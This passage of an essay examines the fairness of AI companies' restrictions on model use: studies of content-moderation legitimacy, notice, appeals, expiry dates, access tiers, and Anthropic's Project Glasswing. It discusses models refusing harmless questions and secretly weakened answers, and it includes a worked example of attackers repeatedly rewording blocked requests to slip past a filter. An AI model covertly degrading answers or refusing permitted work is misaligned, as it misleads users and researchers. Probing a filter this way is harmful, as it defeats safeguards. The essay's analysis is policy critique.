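Most of these remedies change the process for making a decision, not the decision itself. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, measured how much the process matters to Facebook users. They showed 93 Americans four real posts each, on subjects such as vaccines and race, with a decision to remove each post or leave it up. They told participants that a paid contractor had made one decision, an algorithm another, a panel of experts the third and a "digital jury" of ordinary users the fourth. The researchers had actually picked the decisions at random, and had chosen posts that divided an earlier group of participants so that many people would disagree with any decision.

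Participants then rated five statements, including that the decision-maker could be trusted and that it should have the authority to decide. Their answers added up to a legitimacy score between 5 and 25.

The expert panel scored 1.7 points higher on legitimacy than the jury and 1.8 higher than the algorithm. It also scored 1.0 higher than the contractor, but that difference could be chance. The researchers had expected juries to do best because they are independent and democratic. Agreement with the decision mattered far more than who made it. People who fully agreed gave scores about 7.4 points higher than people who completely disagreed. Replacing a jury with experts raised legitimacy about as much as a one-step increase on the five-point agreement scale, such as from neutral to mild agreement.

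One of the five statements was about satisfaction with the decision, which partly explains the effect of agreement, though the pattern was similar when the researchers analysed each statement separately. Because the posts were divisive, disagreement could also have a larger effect. The participants were judging decisions about strangers, whereas a biologist whose own question is refused has more at stake.

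If the result carries over to AI, a company gains most by blocking fewer harmless questions. A better process helps a little, mainly with people who aren't sure whether the refusal was right.

### Notice and reasons

Telling users when a limit applies answers the complaint that a company is deceiving them. Fortune (2026) reported that critics of the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5 thought a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. WinBuzzer (2026) adds the practical objection that secretly weakened answers could distort researchers' evaluations of the model.

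Telling users when a request is blocked also helps attackers. Suppose a filter misses 5% of the disguised versions of a dangerous question. An attacker who sees every block can keep rewording the question and has a 64% chance of getting an answer within 20 attempts. If the model silently gives a bad answer instead, the attacker may not know which attempt worked. A company can limit this risk by suspending accounts that keep testing the filter, or by telling users that a rule applied but not what triggered it, though withholding the trigger also leaves honest users guessing about what to change.

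Giving reasons addresses the complaint that refusals are arbitrary. The studies of removed posts on Reddit suggest that explanations help somewhat, but a company can add a lot of detail without making its process seem any clearer. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, asked 2,936 American adults to report a rule-breaking post through a simulated form. The form's 54 versions varied in the menu of rule categories, the guidelines, whether there was a text box for comments, and whether the form named a human reviewer, a bot or neither. Each person used one randomly chosen version and rated it from 1 to 7 on transparency, meaning how well they could see how the review works, and voice, meaning how fully they could express their objections.

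| Part of the form | Rating | Absent | Simple version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu of rule categories | Transparency | 5.29 | 5.35 | 5.27 |
| Guidelines on prohibited posts | Transparency | 5.15 | 5.33 | 5.44 |
| Text box | Voice | 4.94 | 5.67 | – |

Guidelines made the process seem more transparent, though adding examples to them made no clear further difference. More detailed categories didn't make it seem more transparent, perhaps because a long menu requires people to classify a post without explaining how the platform will judge it. Naming the reviewer made no difference either. The text box had the largest effect, but it took users slightly more effort.

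When Shim and Jhaver asked participants for suggestions, they most often asked to be told the outcome promptly. These participants were reporting someone else's post, so they may differ from people whose own request a model has refused. Still, an AI company could easily add categories and pages to its policies without making users feel better informed. A short notice that names the rule and explains what to do next would probably help more than a passage deep in a long report, which is where Anthropic first disclosed the Fable 5 limit.

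### Entry criteria

A company can address the complaint that it favours its friends by publishing its criteria for access. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic had no formal procedure in spring 2026 for deciding who could use its Mythos models, and organisations spent two months lobbying it for access. Lobbying favours applicants who already know someone at the company. If the criteria are published, rejected applicants can work out which requirement they missed, and outsiders can see whether the requirements favour large firms.

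Attackers can also use the criteria to work out what to fake. If a programme requires a business to be at least a year old, a patient criminal can register one and wait. Anthropic reduces this risk by preferring evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. But established organisations can supply such evidence most easily, so the criteria that are hardest to fake may also exclude the most newcomers.

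### Appeals and independent review

Appeals are meant to correct mistakes, and vetted access programmes do make them. In August 2026, OpenAI removed some people from its Daybreak programme after correcting a fault in its verification process, apologised, and told them to apply again. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reports failing the second check after more than a month of approved access. Support staff said they could neither restore the first result nor change the new one. The first approval may have been the mistake, but without an appeal the user had no way to find out.

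By November, OpenAI sometimes offered rejected applicants another attempt, but its support staff still could not overturn a decision.

The evidence for appeals is mostly indirect. Shim and Jhaver cite earlier research in which people who had a chance to give their side felt more fairly treated even when they lost. Pan and colleagues cite studies showing that people in legal disputes prefer an impartial third party to decide. In their own experiment, though, only 7% of those who trusted algorithms most said their trust depended on being able to appeal to a human.

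Appeals also give attackers a second chance. Suppose 9,900 honest people and 100 attackers apply to a programme, and the first review rejects 10% of the honest people and admits 10% of the attackers. All the rejected applicants appeal, and half of the honest ones and a tenth of the attackers succeed. The programme gains 495 honest members, but the number of attackers admitted rises from 10 to 19. That may be acceptable if members can only analyse malicious software, but not if they can test attacks on power grids. Anthropic already takes a similar risk by letting rejected applicants try again after a week.

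Independent review, which Abiri also recommends, addresses a different complaint, that the company is the judge in its own case. When participants in the Facebook experiment explained why they thought experts were impartial, they seldom mentioned independence and more often cited training and knowledge. But a quarter of all participants worried that contractors would carry out the platform's agenda, while only 2% said this of experts. People may assume that experts are independent until they learn otherwise. If so, a panel could lose much of its appeal once people learn that the company pays it.

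OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release tests and incident reports (Austin, 2026, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*). They modelled it on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and this one has no such overseer. The new authority also isn't designed to hear complaints from rejected researchers.

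Independent review costs money and risks leaks, because reviewers have to see how a filter works or why an application looked suspicious. The best-qualified reviewers may also compete with the applicant or, like the evaluators Karpf worries about, hope for a job at the company.

### Expiry dates

A limit with an expiry date lapses unless the company or government that set it renews it. This addresses the complaint that a temporary danger is used to justify keeping an advantage permanently, because whoever set the limit must justify it again, rather than users having to prove that it is obsolete.

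Expiry dates suit restrictions on AI help with hacking, because these restrictions can soon become obsolete. Withholding Mythos Preview, for example, protected much less once people could download a Chinese model that built attacks about as well as it did. A restriction on help with pathogens shouldn't lapse because somebody missed a deadline. For that, a company could instead set a review date on which it must publish its latest evidence.

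Reviews can become a formality, however. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A review is more likely to matter if whoever imposes the restriction says in advance what evidence would lead them to lift it.

### Researchers and small defenders

Vetted access can favour the organisations that are already best protected. Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase were among the first partners in Project Glasswing, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software has more trouble getting access and fewer people to fix the flaws a model finds.

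Anthropic has tried to correct this with subsidies. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, starting with a small number of large grants. StateScoop reports a further programme worth up to $15 million for American state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Credits pay for use of Anthropic's own models, so they cost the company less than their face value and may win it customers. They still help a town that could not afford the model, but they don't pay anyone to install the repairs.

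Some evidence suggests that approved defenders use their access well. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. The figure doesn't show what smaller organisations would add if they also had access.

Each new member also adds an account that an attacker could steal. Suppose every approved organisation has a 0.1% chance each year of losing control of its account. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200, and over 99% with 5,000. Strict security rules lower the risk but are hardest for small defenders to meet. A company can therefore give many more people access to mild abilities than to dangerous ones, which is the case for having several tiers.

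### Who would assign the tiers

Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, want to extend tiers from one company's programme to all AI systems. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* sets out their three proposed tiers.

| Tier | Intended users | Identity | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Anonymous use is acceptable | Open |
| 2. Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registration, with stricter checks as ability rises | Open or restricted |
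| 3. Frontier | Vetted organisations with an approved purpose | Identity and full records of use | Not public |

An assessor would score each system from 1 to 3 on four measures: how capable it is, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences are in its field of use, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest score sets the tier. Suppose a tutoring program scores 1 on capability, consequences and purpose but 3 on independence, because it can act for long periods without supervision. It goes into Tier 3 with the frontier models. This catches systems that are dangerous in only one respect, but a single harsh score is enough to take a harmless system away from most of its users.

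Whoever gives the scores would therefore have a great deal of power. Toh and Jain consider three candidates. Developers could score their own systems, which is quick, but nobody would check them. Regulators could set legal thresholds, which carry authority but are slow and crude. They prefer independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, with an international standards body to write the criteria. They compare this body to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules that let computers on the internet communicate.

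Anyone may take part in the Task Force's work, and nobody has to adopt its standards, whereas a body that assigned tiers could stop a start-up from publishing its model and a scientist from using one. Safety institutes also depend on AI companies for access to models. The proposal describes no way for developers or users to appeal an assessor's choice of tier, and it gives the public no part in writing the criteria. It does acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates ability among fewer people, and that a broad second tier would reduce this concentration without removing it.

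Public participation would answer the complaint that nobody elected the people who decide. Citizens could help decide which dangers justify a limit and how many honest users it may inconvenience, and leave experts to judge whether a particular question is about vaccines or weapons. In the Facebook experiment, juries of users did worse than experts, and participants feared that the platform wouldn't screen jurors properly and that jurors would impose their own views. But those juries decided individual cases, so the result may not apply to citizens who help set the general rules.

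Ireland's experience with a citizens' assembly is somewhat encouraging. The assembly's 99 citizens considered the country's near-total ban on abortion and recommended changing it, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. The assembly may not have changed many votes, since public opinion was already moving. The process also took months, so an AI company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model would have to act first and consult later. And if citizens can't see secret test results, they have to rely on the company's summary of the danger.

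### Project Glasswing and its successor

Project Glasswing shows which of these remedies one company adopted without being legally required to. Anthropic announced the project on 7 April (*Project Glasswing*, 2026), after finding that its model Mythos Preview could discover and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. One flaw it found had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could repair their systems first. It also committed up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days.

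In June it invited about 150 more organisations. In October it moved the members into the top tier of its expanded Cyber Verification Program.

| Remedy | Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Cyber Verification Program, December 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Public announcement of the withheld model | Users can see when Claude blocks their work | Little |
| Reasons | For the restriction, but not for the choice of each partner | General reasons for rejection | An explanation for each rejected applicant |
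| Entry criteria | None published | Detailed for the lower tiers, vaguer for the top one | The US government's part in the top tier |
| Appeals | None described | Reapplication after seven days | A second reviewer who can reverse the decision |
| Independent review | A suggestion that an outside body might take over the work | None, though the US government helps to review the top tier | A reviewer without a commercial or national interest |
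| Expiry dates | None, only an aim of wider release once safeguards were ready | None | A review date for each tier |
| Small defenders | Donations, and a separate application for open-source maintainers | Individuals may enter the lowest tier | A route upwards for people who work alone |
| Public participation | None | None | Consultation before Anthropic changes the tiers |

The later programme is much better on entry criteria. Anthropic also listed five kinds of reason for turning an organisation down, including the nature of its work, the laws of the country where it operates, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A rejected applicant can use the list to guess the reason but may guess wrong, because Anthropic promises only a decision or a request for more information. In most cases, adding a sentence that names the unmet requirement would take little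 effort. If Anthropic suspects fraud, it could give the details only to an appeal panel.

Appeals are the largest gap, and they needn't be expensive. If 500 rejected applicants appealed each year and three outside experts each spent two hours on every case, the reviews would take 3,000 hours. At $200 an hour, that would cost $600,000, or 0.6% of the credits that Anthropic set aside for Glasswing. Appeals would be harder to arrange for the top tier, because reviewers would need security clearance and the government would have to accept that they might overrule it.

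The transition also favoured existing members. They entered the top tier without needing new approval for current models, while a newcomer must go through an in-depth review with no target date. It is reasonable to avoid disrupting partners who are repairing important systems. But Anthropic chose the first partners before it had published any criteria, so they kept their head start even after the criteria were published. Anthropic could fix this by reviewing existing members under the new rules within, say, a year.

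A security firm can apply to use Claude on a client's systems, or to build a defensive tool whose users can't instruct the model directly. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. This limit prevents an approved firm from giving strangers access to a dangerous model, but it also stops the firm from selling the most flexible kind of security tool. Setting a date to review the limit would reassure such firms that it won't remain after the danger has passed.

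OpenAI's programme is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect towards people who work alone. An approved individual on Anthropic's lowest tier can use the newest Mythos model with fewer cyber blocks. OpenAI gives individuals fewer refusals only on somewhat older models. It keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 for everyone outside its upper tier, and only organisations can apply for that tier. An independent researcher may be as skilled as a firm's employee, but a firm can usually supervise its staff and answer for them. OpenAI could let a university or professional body vouch for independent researchers.

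### When the process is fair and the rule isn't

All these remedies could make a captured rule look fair. A company that limits its model mainly to hamper competitors could publish clear criteria, answer every applicant politely and set up a panel of distinguished experts, and the limit would still hamper competitors.

In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) describe a related risk in how American states govern their own use of AI. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and analysed 49 policy documents from 19 states. North Carolina already has rules in force for tracking which AI systems the state runs. Agencies are supposed to notify people whom AI may affect, but those people have no enforceable right to that notice, and procedures for challenging an AI decision are still only advisory. They call the risk "legitimacy before protection",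 meaning that a state may win trust by publishing lists and plans before anyone can challenge a decision. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and haven't shown that it has happened.

Anthropic's two-day target for lower-tier applications similarly tells applicants what to expect but gives them no remedy if the company misses it. A company or government can also withdraw what it offers at its own discretion. In 2024 the US government required federal agencies to notify people of some uses of AI and give them a chance to opt out, but it dropped both requirements in 2025.

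An institution can create an impression of fairness with little effort. In the flagging experiment, the text box raised people's sense of having a voice by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale, although the form was a simulation and no moderator would ever read their comments. Pan and colleagues' results suggest a limit to this kind of deception, because disagreement with a decision outweighed anything the process could add. A well-designed form is unlikely to win over a start-up that loses its main product to a safety rule. It may more easily mislead bystanders, who have less reason to look closely.

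A company could let critics check whether its remedies ever change anything by publishing how many appeals succeed, how many newcomers it admits and which limits it has lifted. If 500 people appeal and none succeeds, either the first reviewers are very accurate or the appeals panel isn't really reviewing their decisions. An outside auditor could find out which by re-examining a random sample of cases.

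Even a panel that often rules against the company may be limited to deciding whether an applicant meets the entry criteria. If the criteria exclude anyone who competes with the company, the panel will turn competitors away even when it applies them fairly and consistently. To prevent this, the panel would need the power to remove criteria that don't serve safety, and a company is unlikely to grant that power unless a law requires it.
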